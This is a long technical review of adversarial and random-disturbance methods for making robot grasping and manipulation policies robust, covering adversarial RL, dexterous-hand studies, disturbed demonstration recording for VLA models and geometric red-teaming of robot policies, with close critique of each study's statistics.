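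The most recent fix changes when the adversary should attack. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, found that in RARL a simulated walker spent much of its training nearly motionless with its torso low and tilted, where it could learn little about walking. They deduct reward from the adversary when the protagonist is already in danger of falling. On the walking task, training against this adversary produced higher rewards and less variation than training against one that ignored the danger. Training against an adversary that attacked harder at such moments gave the worst results.

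The full method, which also corrects for disagreement between the two networks that estimate future reward, scored highest on all four tasks against a new adversary. But with five runs per method, its lead over the runner-up was never more than about 1.2 standard errors, which could easily be due to chance. In the same experiment, limited rationality beat RARL on two tasks and lost to it on the other two, so the large advantage of limited rationality over RARL in Reddi and colleagues' 15 tasks may depend on the choice of tasks and measures.

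### The price in undisturbed performance

A policy trained for the worst case may perform less well when nothing goes wrong. In the one-step grasping game, α sets how much lifting success the robot gives up for a firmer hold. The tradeoff is less simple in a game of many steps, because caution can affect every movement.

Huang and colleagues varied the adversary's weight w on a simulated moon landing in which the engines respond late. The adversary chose the delay during training, and each test used a fixed delay. Policies trained at w = 0.4 and 0.5 coped well with different delays. Those trained at w = 0 weren't robust, and those trained at 0.6 and at 1, where the adversary is purely hostile, were too cautious and earned less reward. Letting the algorithm adjust w during training worked about as well as the best fixed values.

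The effect of adversarial training on performance without an adversary varies widely between studies. Jian and colleagues' claw succeeded every time when undisturbed, whether or not it had adversarial training. Their two-arm protagonist did slightly worse against random movements after adversarial training, and Ma and colleagues' best car earned slightly less reward. Lee and Lee's policies had an average cost of 1.91 on the undisturbed single pole, compared with 0.61 for ordinary training. On the undisturbed double pole, their cost was about a thirtieth of that for ordinary training.

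Training for robustness seems to reduce performance most where ordinary training already works well, as with the single pole. Balancing two poles is much harder, and a run ends as soon as the poles fall too far. An adversary may help there because it gives the protagonist practice in recovering from near-falls, which also happen without an adversary. Pinto and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Their method made little difference on the simple tasks, and its largest percentage gain was on Walker2d, where ordinary training often failed.

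### Errors that a push does not imitate

Lee and Lee also tested RARL's premise that training against forces prepares a policy for masses that differ from those in training. For the double pole, they halved or doubled the mass of each link without giving the policy the new values, and applied no push. Their method had the lowest cost in eight of nine combinations. In the ninth, where the lower link had half its normal mass and the upper link twice its normal mass, the two methods trained against a force adversary had the highest costs of the six main methods, 6.75 for RARL and 6.17 for Lee and Lee's method. The best policy, with a cost of 1.65, had trained with an adversary that sometimes replaced its commands instead of pushing the poles.

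During training, the adversary could push the upper link only sideways, but a heavier link also adds a downward load, so the adversary could not reproduce this error. On the single pole, policies trained with randomly varied weights and no adversary had the lowest cost in the worst combination of masses.

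## Grasping studies without a learning opponent

Several recent grasping studies use no learning opponent. Their robot hands have three to five fingers and as many as 24 joints, so describing a grasp takes far more than a point and an angle. Some studies train the hand in a simulator that pushes the object at random. Others use a planning program that calculates how the object could escape and adjusts the grasp to prevent it.

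### An adversary that nobody trained

In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), OpenAI trained a five-fingered hand in simulation to turn the cube. One source of disturbance followed Pinto and colleagues' two adversarial papers, but used a network with random weights instead of a trained adversary. The network always gives the same output for the same input, so its disturbances have a pattern, unlike pure noise, but nothing steers that pattern toward the policy's weaknesses. OpenAI used it to imitate physical effects that the simulator left out.

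OpenAI also found a way to set the strength of random disturbances without guessing. Domain randomization varies the simulator's settings, such as friction and gravity, so that the policy can't rely on exact values. In OpenAI's automatic version, each setting starts at a value measured on the real robot. The program then tests the policy at the edge of the current range, widening the range if the policy does well and narrowing it if the policy does badly. The random networks' settings also had ranges adjusted this way, so the disturbances could grow as the policy improved.

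The hand practiced for the equivalent of about 13,000 years. It faced the random networks together with many other variations, so its skill with the cube doesn't show how much the networks contributed.

### Random forces in simulation

Later researchers more often push the object directly. *Mana* (2026), which trains a hand to use tools with moving parts, applies random forces with a standard deviation between 5% and 20% of the tool's weight, replacing each force after several time steps. *Dex4D* (2026) gives the object a random horizontal velocity and spin every four seconds. *Mana* calls force-related randomization "essential" for physical robustness, but that category also includes variation in motor noise, friction and mass, so the remark isn't evidence about the pushes alone.

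The duration of a push matters because brief, independent pushes largely cancel out. If a simulator draws a new force 40 times a second, the average force over one second is typically only about a sixth as large as a single push. Atar, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *In-Hand Manipulation of Articulated Tools with Dexterous Robot Hands with Sim-to-Real Transfer*, avoid this with a random walk. The force at each step is the previous force plus a small random change:

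Fₜ = clip(Fₜ₋₁ + ΔFₜ, Fₘᵢₙ, Fₘₐₓ)

The clip function keeps the force within fixed limits, and a torque follows the same rule. Such a force can pull in one direction for a while, as gravity does when the arm tilts. Atar and colleagues gradually increased the size of the force during training. The hand had to open and close a surgical clamp, tongs, pliers, a laparoscopic instrument and a stapler without losing its grip.

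They compared policies trained with and without these forces, and the tool shifted less in the hand under the policy trained with them. They show this only as curves from a simulation and give no number for the overall gain. The test also used the same kind of drifting force as the training, which favors the policy trained with it.

All the policies compared on the real hand had been trained with the drifting forces. The basic policy, which used only joint positions as input, succeeded every time with three tools, but in only 30% of about ten runs with the pliers and 20% with the clamp. A policy trained by imitation, also without touch sensing, reached 70% with the pliers and 90% with the clamp. Adding touch and motor-force sensors, along with a correction network trained on fewer than 50 successful real runs, raised success to 100% with all five tools. Training with random forces in simulation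 had therefore left the basic policy unreliable with two tools, and data from the real hand helped to correct this.

Random forces are a reasonable substitute for a targeted attack only if they hit the grasp's weak direction often enough. If a grasp has one weak direction and any push within 30° of it frees the object, a random push in three dimensions will succeed about once in 15 tries. If the disturbance also includes a twist, it has six components, and the chance drops to about one in 170 when force and torque are on comparable scales. Atar and colleagues ran 8,192 simulated hands at once, so about 48 of them would meet the weak direction at any moment. Random search is therefore practical in simulation, but a real robot like the Baxter, with about 700 snatches, needs a better-informed opponent.

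However, a robot can encounter a force in the weak direction without learning from it, because a failure that happens once in 170 tries hardly changes the average reward. Random pulls similarly left the neck grasp of the bottle ranked first. A drifting force reduces this problem because it passes through many directions during a 50-second run, and one drop ends the run.

### A hand that resisted forces it had not trained with

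A hand can also learn to resist pushes without being pushed in training. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) present RobustDexGrasp, a policy for a four-fingered hand on a robot arm, in *Robust Dexterous Grasping of General Objects*. They first trained a teacher policy that had access to the object's full shape and all contact forces. A student policy with only one camera view and noisy joint readings then learned by imitating the teacher and later by reinforcement learning. Both policies were trained in simulation with 35 objects.

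To test the policy, the researchers 3D-printed 30 other objects and placed each in five random positions. They compared the policy with DexGraspNet, a program that calculates a fixed hand pose from a complete model of the object. In some tests they moved the object after the camera had recorded it. In others they put a 250 g weight on the object once the hand had grasped it, adding a downward force of about 2.5 N. In simulation, the 2.5 N force could point in any direction.

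| Success rate | No disturbance | Object moved up to 3 cm | Object moved up to 5 cm | 2.5 N force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobustDexGrasp, real hand | 92.0% | 87.3% | 76.7% | 84.0% |
| DexGraspNet, real hand | 60.7% | 44.7% | 37.3% | 48.0% |
| RobustDexGrasp, simulation | 95.3% | 89.3% | 75.3% | 92.0% |
| DexGraspNet, simulation | 66.7% | 50.0% | 45.3% | 55.3% |

RobustDexGrasp is clearly the better method, with or without the weight, but it is less clear that it copes better with the weight itself. Adding the weight lowered its success rate by 8 points and DexGraspNet's by 12.7. Each success rate comes from 150 tries, so the difference between the two drops could easily be due to chance. Hui Zhang, writing in Robohub's *CoRL2025* (2025), calls the added force significant. That is true for a light toy, but less so for the heaviest objects in the study's larger test, which weighed 610 g.

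RobustDexGrasp lists training variations in friction, the stiffness and damping of the joint controllers, and errors in the measured positions of the joints and links, but no pushes on the object. Its test results are therefore not evidence for random-force training, though the test looks like one that such training should prepare for.

Other parts of the method could explain the firm grip. The reward is higher when the fingers press on the object, which encourages a tight hold. The policy also updates the finger positions five times a second, while DexGraspNet closes the hand to a fixed pose.

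### Choosing grasps with a fixed set of pushes

A simulator can also apply the same pushes to many candidate grasps and keep the ones that hold. Gupta, Mirzaee and Yuan (2026), in *Grasp to Act*, did this for a hand that had to use a hammer, a saw, a kitchen knife and a ladle. The program generated grasps near the spot where a person had held the tool. It then applied a force along each of three axes, in both directions, and a torque around each axis, also in both directions. Each of these 12 disturbances grew steadily from zero to a maximum. The grasp's score is the average share of the test that it survived before the tool slipped:

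S = (1/12) × Σ (tᵢ / tₘₐₓ)

Here tᵢ is the time until the tool slipped in test i, and tₘₐₓ is the length of the test.

An average score can hide a weak direction. A grasp that holds fully in 11 tests and slips immediately in the twelfth scores 0.92, while a grasp that slips at 90% of the maximum in every test scores only 0.90, even though it has no weak direction. Testing with an adversary would reverse this ranking because the adversary would attack the first grasp in its weak direction. Scoring each grasp by its lowest result would also reverse the ranking, without any learning.

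The selected grasps held the tools in all simulated runs of the five tasks (hammering, sawing, cutting, stirring and scooping). Policies that had to find their own grasp during training were less reliable, and the basic version kept hold of the saw in 55% of runs and the knife in 81%. Selection helped only when the list included a firm grasp. When Gupta and colleagues applied the same 12 tests to grasps from a geometric planner, the planner's grasps failed in every task because only the fingertips touched the tool.

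After choosing a grasp, they trained a policy to make small finger corrections while the simulator applied the forces of the task, such as the resistance of batter to a spoon. They measured these forces with a gauge and varied them by 30% in training. Such forces are neither random in direction nor chosen to cause failure. The corrections reduced the hammer's average rotation in the hand from 7.3° to 1.4°. In ten real trials per task, the full method also had the least slip and the highest task completion. With the policy that had found its own grasp, the hammer and saw slipped from the hand.

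Researchers can also use this kind of test to compare hands rather than policies. *Beyond Anthropomorphism* (2025) applied random forces of up to 5 N to a simulated ball, changing the force every second. A hand that could spread its fourth and fifth digits together resisted these forces better than the same hand without that movement.

### An opponent inside the planner

The 1992 measure ε already contains a computed opponent that always pushes in the direction where the grasp is weakest. The measure needs no learning or physical trials, but it relies on a model of the contacts, and it predicted survival of a shake barely better than chance. According to *IORA* (2026), most planners also leave out how the motors transmit force to the contacts, so a hand may be unable to produce the combination of forces that the calculation relies on. Enwerem and colleagues cite a proof that addresses uncertain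 contacts by comparing the planned set of contact forces with the set that results from perturbing them. The grasp withstands any disturbance smaller than the margin between the two sets.

Chen, He and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Game-Theoretic Algorithm for Dexterous Grasp Synthesis*, give the opponent a movement to choose instead of a force. The first player controls the hand's configuration x. The second moves the object by δ, six numbers that describe a small shift and rotation. The function φ(x, δ) is negative when the hand and the moved object would overlap. The two players solve these problems:

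Hand: minimize J(x), subject to φ(x, 0) ≥ 0 and φ(x, δ) ≤ 0

Object: maximize ‖δ‖², subject to φ(x, δ) ≥ 0

J measures how far the fingertips are from the object's surface. The opponent searches for the largest small movement of the object that doesn't make it collide with the hand. The hand then changes its configuration to block that movement, and the search repeats. Unlike the participants in Duan and colleagues' study, this opponent can twist the object.

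The program repeats the exchange up to ten times, which takes 0.26 to 1.04 seconds on a laptop, depending on the hand. If the object's best movement shrinks to zero, the hand has enclosed it. Sometimes the hand and object instead cycle through the same moves. In one example, the hand could never trap a box, which kept alternating between a position on the left and one on the right. Learned opponents can also fail to settle, but this program detects the lack of progress and stops.

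The calculation ignores friction, so it rejects any grasp that relies on friction alone, such as a firm pinch on a smooth block. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the method overly cautious. Hammers, large boxes and cylindrical cans are hard to enclose completely, and the algorithm has trouble converging on them.

They tested the grasps in simulation on 58 objects, with 100 tries per object and hand. The simulator pushed the object for one second in each of six directions, and a grasp succeeded if the object had moved less than 2 cm at the end. For comparison they used D(R,O), a learned planner trained on 48 of the 58 objects, and a one-player version of their own method with the object's moves removed. The comparison figures in the table are calculated from the differences they report.

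| Hand | D(R,O) | One player | Two players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrett (3 fingers) | 78.9% | not reported in the text | 76.6% |
| Allegro (4 fingers) | 70.5% | 35.0% | 75.7% |
| ShadowHand (5 fingers) | 55.4% | 40.7% | 75.0% |

Removing the opponent lowered the success rate by 41 points on the Allegro hand and 34 on the ShadowHand. The average loss over the three hands is 25.56 points in the paper's results section and 27.40 in its abstract. These averages imply a loss of only about 2 to 7 points on the three-fingered Barrett hand. The Allegro figure may be an error, however, because its reported loss of 40.74 is the same number as the one-player success rate on the ShadowHand.

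The one-player version has no measure of stability and only brings the fingertips into contact with the object without overlap. The comparison shows that planning against an escape is much better than not planning for stability, but a simpler check might work as well. Chen and colleagues could have tested whether the search for the best escape matters by having the hand block a fixed list of movements, or random ones.

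The pushes were also gentle. Their force in newtons was half the object's mass in kilograms, or about 5% of its weight. On the ShadowHand, Chen and colleagues raised the force to 7.5 times the mass, or about three quarters of the weight, and the two-player version outperformed the one-player version throughout.

On real hands, the method succeeded in 35 of 40 tries with the LEAP hand (87.5%) and 34 of 40 with the ShadowHand (85.0%). The 95% intervals are about 74–95% and 71–93%. The tries covered only four objects, and success meant holding the object for three seconds with nothing pushing on it. Chen and colleagues did not test the one-player version or D(R,O) on the real hands, so the opponent's benefit on that hardware is unknown.

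### Comparisons still missing

None of these studies compares random, computed and learned opponents on the same hand. Atar and colleagues and Chen and colleagues each compared their method, only in simulation, with a version that had no opponent. In Lee and Lee's balancing tasks, random pushes gave part of the benefit of a learned adversary, but balancing poles is too different from grasping to show which opponent works best for it. Scores can't be compared across studies, because the forces range from a twentieth of the object's weight to a fixed 5 N and each study defines success differently.

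A fair experiment would train the same hand under four conditions, each for the same number of simulated steps: no opponent, drifting random forces, computed escapes and a learned adversary. Gupta and colleagues' 12 growing disturbances would make a good common test, provided the researchers reported the result for the direction in which the grasp was weakest as well as the average.

Until someone compares a learned adversary with simpler methods, the case for using one is weak for holding a rigid object of known shape. In about a second, a planner can search for ways the object could escape the grasp, and a simulator can apply thousands of random forces. A learned adversary has more to offer when the best moment to attack depends on what the robot is doing, or when every trial has to take place on a real robot.

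## Demonstrations recorded while a second person interferes

Much of what VLA models can do comes from imitation learning on real robots. A person steers the robot through a task while the system records the camera images and the movements, and a network learns to produce similar movements from similar images. In *Adversarial Data Collection* (March 2025), Siyuan Huang, Yue Liao and colleagues added a human adversary to this process. One person steers the robot while a second person moves the object it is reaching for.

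Most VLA models have no memory and choose each movement from the current images and instruction alone. Each recorded frame is therefore a separate training example, made up of the images, the instruction and the operator's movement. A 30-second recording of a robot moving an orange gives hundreds of nearly identical examples. The team estimates that more than 70% of consecutive frames repeat the same scene and instruction. They argue that interference makes the frames differ, so each recording contains more to learn from.

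### Moving the fruit as the gripper arrives

Each recording starts with the object at a random position. Before the gripper gets close, the second person may move the object to another part of the table. Once the gripper is within 15 cm, they nudge or turn the object, so the person steering the robot has to line up the grasp again. They may also move the target container or change the instruction partway through, for example by naming a different plate after the robot has picked up the orange. They time the nudge to disrupt the grasp but don't choose the direction that would disrupt it most, so the nudge falls between a random and a targeted disturbance.

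The team first tried this with a small network and a low-cost two-armed robot that had to pick up a transparent plastic cup. The hardware was unstable, so they give no success rates. They report that training on disturbed recordings made the policy more robust, but that its gripper wavered when the cup's height changed. One explanation they offer is that a small network can't absorb such varied data.

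For the main experiment, the team used π0, an openly available VLA model, on AgiBot's G1 robot. The model had already trained on AgiBot's large data set. The team then trained one copy on ordinary recordings and another on disturbed recordings of the same job, picking up a fruit and putting it on a colored plate. Neither set showed the robot placing a kiwi, so that the tests could include a task the model had to piece together from tasks it had learned.

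| | Ordinary recordings | Disturbed recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes | 120 | 80 |
| Frames | 90,000 | 96,000 |
| Recording time per episode | 25 s | 40 s |
| Checking and labeling per episode | 10 s | 15 s |
| Object positions | Near the center of the table | Across the whole table |
| Table height | One | Varied |

An episode is everything recorded between two resets of the scene. The team calculates that both methods take about 46 milliseconds per frame, but that figure leaves out the second person. With that person's 40 seconds per episode included, the disturbed set took about 127 minutes of human time and the ordinary set took 70. The team replies that interfering takes less skill than steering and isn't continuous.

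### Scores of 0.89 and 0.24

The robot tried each task ten times, and the team scored picking and placing separately. The model trained on disturbed recordings averaged 0.89 across tests with still objects and tests with interference, while the model trained on ordinary recordings averaged 0.24. A model trained on about a fifth of the disturbed recordings, or roughly 16 episodes, scored 0.65, and one trained on half of them scored 0.74.

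The picking and placing scores are not success rates for the whole job. At the greatest table height, the ordinary model picked up the fruit in 3 of 10 tries but placed it in 5 of 10, which is impossible if placing counts only after a successful pick in the same try. If the two steps were scored separately and their outcomes are independent, the better model would complete both in about 78% of tries when disturbed (0.83 × 0.94), and the model trained on a fifth of the data in about 44%.

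Some scores also vary in ways the paper doesn't explain. With still objects at the normal height, the better model succeeded in every try in the detailed results, but its summary scores are 0.90 for picking and 0.875 for placing under what seem to be the same conditions. At the greatest height, it never placed the kiwi when the objects lay near the center but placed it in half the tries when they lay elsewhere. A score based on ten tries can depend a lot on luck, and the team doesn't report training either model more than once.

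Still, the gap between 0.89 and 0.24 is much too large to be due to chance. When a person moved the object or the plate during the task, the model trained on disturbed recordings succeeded in 53 of 60 tries (95% interval 78–94%) and the other model in none (0–6%). The cause of the gap is harder to establish, because the two sets of recordings differed in more than the interference.

### Variety without interference

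The ordinary recordings kept the fruit near the center of the table at a single height, while the disturbed ones varied its position and height. Each score in the table below is an average across picking, placing, and placing the kiwi.

| Test | Ordinary recordings | Disturbed recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Normal height, objects near the center | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Normal height, objects elsewhere | 0 | 1.00 |
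| Second height, near the center | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Second height, elsewhere | 0 | 1.00 |
| Greatest height, near the center | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| Greatest height, elsewhere | 0 | 0.77 |
| Normal height, a person moves the object or plate | 0 | 0.88 |

In test conditions that the ordinary recordings covered, the two models did about equally well, succeeding in 28 and 30 of 30 tries. Even with nobody interfering, the ordinary model got worse as the table height changed and failed completely when the fruit lay away from the center.

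That failure also undermines the test with interference, in which the team placed objects all over the table. The ordinary model already failed at this when nothing moved, so its score of 0 doesn't show that it reacts badly to a moving object. To test its reactions, the team would have had to start the fruit near the center and move it only a little.

The claim that disturbed data are more than five times as efficient has the same weakness. It is based on comparing 16 varied episodes with 120 episodes that all show nearly the same scene. Another thousand recordings at the center would presumably not have taught the robot to reach the corners either, so the comparison can't show how many ordinary episodes it takes to match one disturbed episode.

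One test may be less affected. The team blanked out one camera at a time while the objects stayed still, and the model trained on disturbed recordings scored 0.55 on average, while the ordinary model scored 0. The ordinary model worked well near the center with all its cameras, so a score of 0 there would be a real drop in performance. But the team doesn't report where the objects were in this test.

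Interference may add useful examples that varied starting positions don't, because a skilled operator steering toward a still orange nearly always has the gripper well lined up by the time it gets close. The recordings therefore contain very few frames in which the gripper is 10 cm above the table and off to one side, and a policy that drifts into that position has almost no examples to follow. A nudge when the gripper is within 15 cm of the orange produces such frames. Measuring this benefit would require ordinary recordings with the same number of frames and the same spread of positions and heights as the disturbed ones.

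### A partial replication in simulation

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison in *MOVE*. Their method keeps the objects moving steadily during each demonstration, then trains the policy on the recordings. They tested it against ordinary recording and against their version of *Adversarial Data Collection*, in which the object occasionally jumps to a new random place during a demonstration. They used ten simulated tasks, gave every method the same number of time steps, and repeated both the recording and the training three times. Objects, targets and the camera had random positions in all the data, including the ordinary data.

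Training on ordinary data gave an average success rate of 22.2%, compared with 27.6% for data with jumping objects and 39.1% for data with steadily moving objects. The jumps helped on seven tasks and hurt on three (assembling, disassembling and opening a window). The average gain from the jumps was 5.5 points (95% interval about −1 to +12, treating each task as one observation), far less than the 65-point difference on the AgiBot robot.

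This tests only part of the original method. The demonstrations came from programs that know the exact position of every object, so there were no human mistakes or retries to learn from. Wang and colleagues also described no nudges timed to the grasp or changes of instruction. Their own method did better on all ten tasks, a result they had an interest in finding.

Another of their experiments shows how much the choice of ordinary data matters. They recorded a simulated robot picking up an object at only nine points, then tested the trained policies over the whole area. The policy trained on still objects succeeded in 29.5% of the tests, and the policy trained on moving ones in 80.8%. When they spread the same number of recordings evenly over the area, the success rates were 66% and 74%, so most of the advantage of training on moving objects disappeared. Recordings made near the center of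 one table are even less varied than recordings made at nine spread-out points.

Wang and colleagues also tested a real arm putting an orange on a tray. During recording, a second operator outside the camera's view moved the orange or the tray with transparent 3D-printed tongs. With 35,000 time steps of data, the robot succeeded in 7 of 30 tries after training on moving objects and in 1 of 30 after ordinary training (p ≈ 0.05). With 75,000 steps, it succeeded 11 and 7 times, respectively, a difference that could easily be chance. Roughly doubling the ordinary data thus raised success about as much as moving the objects did. Ordinary recording also needed a second person, to reposition the objects between demonstrations. This supports the earlier team's view that the extra labor is modest, at least in laboratories that already work in pairs.

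### Trying again after an empty grasp

The most interesting behavior in *Adversarial Data Collection* was the robot's recovery from mistakes. In one recorded run, it tried to grasp a peach and missed, then adjusted its aim without help and succeeded on the next attempt.

A model with no memory can learn to retry a missed grasp only if its training data include frames recorded after a miss. These frames show a closed, empty gripper just above a fruit. In ordinary recordings, a closed gripper next to a fruit has almost always caught it, and the operator lifts next. After a miss, the model is therefore likely to lift and move to the plate with an empty gripper. If the recordings also contain misses, the model has examples in which the operator opened the gripper and reached down again.

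Siyuan Huang and colleagues attribute the retries to two effects of the nudges. The nudges make grasps start from many different hand positions, which prepares the model for unusual starts. They also make the person steering miss now and then, and the recordings keep both the miss and the second attempt. Both explanations are plausible, but the team did not count how often either model retried. Both models started from the same version of π0, so counting retries over a set of deliberately spoiled grasps would have shown what the disturbed recordings added.

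The value of retrying is easy to work out. Suppose a grasp succeeds with probability p, and after each failure the robot tries again with probability r. Its overall chance of success S satisfies

S = p + (1 − p) × r × S, so S = p / [1 − r × (1 − p)]

With p = 0.7 and no retries, the robot succeeds 70% of the time. If it retries after 80% of its failures, it succeeds 92% of the time. Without retries, p would have to rise to 0.92 to match that.

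### An adversary who wants the robot to succeed

Retrying makes a weak grasp much less of a disadvantage, though a firm one is still better. In the earlier bottle example, a single attempt under the best pull succeeds 9% of the time if the robot holds the neck and 64% if it holds the middle. If the robot retries after 90% of its failures, these figures rise to 50% and 95%. This assumes that the bottle is still within reach and unbroken after every fall. Retrying helps little with a full glass of water, so holding on matters as much as before.

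*Adversarial Data Collection* mostly trains the robot to try again. The second person acts before the fingers close, or moves the plate while the robot is carrying the fruit, but doesn't pull on an object that the robot is holding. Pinto and colleagues and Duan and colleagues applied disturbances only after a successful lift, which taught the robot where to hold. If an operator always gripped the bottle by the neck, the model would learn that habit, and the second person's interference wouldn't correct it. Operators may well choose firm grips without being told, as the people in the 2010 shaking experiment did, but no one tests those grips during recording.

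The training rule also differs from the grasping game. Imitation learning looks for the weights W that solve

min over W of the average, over all recorded frames, of error( policy(images, instruction), operator's movement )

The second person affects only which frames are in the average, since this formula has no second player and no adversary weight α. If they push the orange off the table, there is no successful demonstration to copy, whereas in the grasping game a successful attack gave the network its most useful label. A disturbance is therefore useful only if the person steering can overcome it, so that person's skill limits how strong the interference can usefully be.

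A second operator who loses interest can also do less harm than a human adversary who does, because the recordings only become less varied when the nudging stops. When one of Duan and colleagues' participants stopped using pulls that worked, the robot received full scores for weak grasps.

The two people work together to record successful demonstrations, even though the method is called "adversarial data collection." Language researchers had already used that term for a practice closer to real opposition, in which people write questions they hope a model will answer wrongly.

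### Teaching recovery in other ways

A person who nudges an orange has to guess which mistakes the robot will make later. *RaC* (2025) instead takes its examples from the robot's actual mistakes. The policy runs by itself until it is about to fail, when a person takes over, returns the robot to a position the policy knows, and completes the current step. The episode then ends. The paper describes takeovers as more effective than asking operators to stage failures.

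*LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026) collects recovery examples without anyone interfering. In simulation, the operator starts from a saved failure and has to complete the task without seeing how the original successful run went. *Imagining Recovery* (2026) deliberately leaves out recovery examples. It trains its VLA model on 300 undisturbed recordings. Displaced objects, collisions and changes of instruction first appear in the tests, so any recovery has to come from a method that works while the robot is running.

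Takeovers have two drawbacks compared with interference. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robotic Data Inoculation* that someone has to wait for the policy to fail by chance, and a rare mistake may take many runs to appear. Once a person takes control, the robot also quickly returns to the kind of state an expert would be in, so only the first moments show how to recover.

Their alternative puts a program in the place of the second person. The operator sends a command a, and the robot carries out

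a + c × Δ

where Δ is the program's change, with every component between −1 and 1, and c is a fixed limit that serves as the program's budget. The operator sees the robot go slightly astray and corrects it, which records a recovery. The program keeps each change for half a second, because people couldn't react to changes that came faster.

Li and colleagues use reinforcement learning to train the program to choose Δ so that the task succeeds, whereas an adversary would choose Δ to make it fail. They give two reasons why a helpful program still produces useful disturbances. First, it learns from the same growing data and with the same goal as the final policy, so its errors should resemble that policy's. Second, its estimates of what will help are poor early in training, so it steers the robot into bad positions. Earlier researchers had added random noise to the operator's commands, but much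 of that noise is wasted because it hardly affects the outcome, as when the gripper turns slightly while picking up a cube.

On three precise tasks with a real arm (balancing cubes, plugging in a USB-C cable and removing a key from a keyboard), policies trained on these recordings matched or beat those trained without the program's changes. The tasks involve a lot of contact, and the changes continue while the robot holds the cable or the tool, so the operator practices correcting errors after the grasp. Nudging the fruit doesn't provide that practice. However, the program disturbs the robot's movement, not the object, so a loose grip can go unnoticed.

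### What AgiBot did with the method

AgiBot made the robot in the 2025 study and collected the data both models were first trained on. Four of the paper's eight authors worked there, including both corresponding authors. Team AgiBot-World's *AgiBot World Colosseo* (2025), a poster from the following month, presents the method as one of three parts of the company's platform, along with its data set and robot model. The company had a commercial reason to want these results, though that doesn't make them wrong. In the tests with interference, a person moved the objects by hand, and it is unclear from the paper whether that person knew which model was running.

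No outside laboratory appears to have repeated the full experiment. The paper promised a large open data set called ADC-Robotics, but nothing seems to have been released under that name. However, AgiBot (2025) published recordings of disturbed demonstrations in June 2025 for a competition. They cover ten tasks on a real robot, such as making a sandwich and taking detergent off a moving conveyor. Each task has hundreds of recordings, and AgiBot added 50 more per task in August. The company says that the disturbances reduce the amount of data a model needs, but the release describes no undisturbed recordings of the same tasks that other researchers could use to check this.

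The company's later data sets also include mistakes, though a second person didn't always cause them. In June 2026, AGIBOT (2026), as it now spells its name, released recordings in which operators explore how objects behave, including missed grasps, collisions and drops. In September, AGIBOT (2026) added 11,430 real-robot recordings meant for reinforcement learning, with labels on 26,493 stretches of disturbance and 10,684 of human intervention. AGIBOT didn't say in the announcement what caused the disturbances. If people caused many of them, researchers could use the labels to compare policies trained with and without those stretches.

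### People who take over instead of interfering

Reinforcement learning on real robots would suit a true human adversary, since the robot learns from its failures as well as its successes. However, no study published up to October 2026 appears to have had people disturb a real robot during this kind of training. People do take part, but to help the robot. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), people corrected the robot during training and forced its gripper open during tests.

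Later studies kept that division of roles. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) trained a robot on eight tasks while a person with a foot pedal could step in, and allowed for people's corrections often being imperfect. In *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026), a person takes control of a many-fingered hand before a failure becomes irreversible.

The demand on people's attention helps explain this. A takeover prevents damage and shows the robot a better movement, whereas a disturbance uses up a slow real-world trial and may break a part. Researchers are trying to reduce even the number of takeovers. *UniIntervene* (2026) automates part of the decision to step in, and on five real tasks it needed 57% fewer human interventions than the 2024 method while raising the average success rate by 8.6%.

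## Red-team tests of robot policies and the use made of the failures

Researchers increasingly use programs to find ways to make robots fail. Most of these programs take a trained policy, change the scene or the object, and run the policy in a simulator until it fails. Some researchers use the failures to retrain the policy, some use them to train a separate monitor, and some only report them.

### Shapes that defeat a policy

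In *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*, Goel, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for small changes to an object's shape that make a robot fail. Their program represents the object as a mesh, a surface made of triangles. It moves a few points of the mesh, called handles, and keeps others in place, while a deformation model bends the rest of the surface smoothly to follow. A vision-language model, which processes images and text together, proposes the handles from pictures of the object, or a person can choose them.

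The program then searches for the handle movements θ that solve

minimize J(π, D(θ)), subject to D(θ) being a plausible shape

Here D(θ) is the deformed object and J is the success rate of the policy π on it. The simulator returns only a score for each shape, without indicating which changes would lower it. The program therefore creates many random deformations, runs the policy on each from varied starting positions, and keeps the shapes with the lowest scores. It copies those, changes some of their handles at random, and repeats. The policy does not change during the search.

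The researchers attacked policies for three tasks. For grasping, they tested Contact-GraspNet, a network that proposes grasps for a two-fingered gripper, on 22 household objects. The table gives the average fall in success as a share of the original rate, so a fall from 80% to 20% counts as 75%. The vision-language model chose the handles for grasping, and people chose them for the other two tasks.

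| Task | Loss of success, free search | Loss with a limit on handle movement |
|---|---|---|
| Grasping | 76% | 58% |
| Opening a drawer | 99% | 45% |
| Inserting a plug, policy that receives exact positions | 74% | 61% |
| Inserting a plug, policy that receives 3D camera points | 72% | 43% |

In the grasping task, random deformation did nearly as well as the search. Moving the same handles at random gave a loss of 65%, against 76% for the full search. A targeted opponent also added little with Duan and colleagues' loosely held bottle.

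For the plug, Goel and colleagues picked two of the shapes that caused failures. For each one, they retrained a copy of the first insertion policy on that shape and the original plug. They also 3D-printed both shapes and made 40 real-world attempts with each.

| Insertion policy | Original plug, simulated / real | Shape 1, simulated / real | Shape 2, simulated / real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 96% / 90% | 25% / 22.5% | 45% / 55% |
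| Retrained on shape 1 | 87.5% / 85% | 87.8% / 90% | – |
| Retrained on shape 2 | 96% / 95% | – | 93.8% / 82.5% |

The real-world results matter because a search that picks the shape with the worst of many noisy scores tends to exaggerate how hard that shape is. The printed shapes were about as hard as the simulator had predicted. The gains from retraining are also too large to be chance. On shape 1, the 95% interval for the success rate was 12% to 38% before retraining and 77% to 96% after. The researchers say that retraining preserved performance on the original plug. This is true for shape 2, but after retraining on shape 1, simulated success on the original plug fell by 8.5 points.

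Each policy was tested only on the shape it had practiced on, so the table doesn't show whether either had become better at handling altered plugs in general. The second insertion policy practiced on five shapes at once and improved from 31% to 81%, but it was tested only on those five. A new search against the retrained policy would be the equivalent of Vinitsky and colleagues' swapped opponents, but the main results don't include one.

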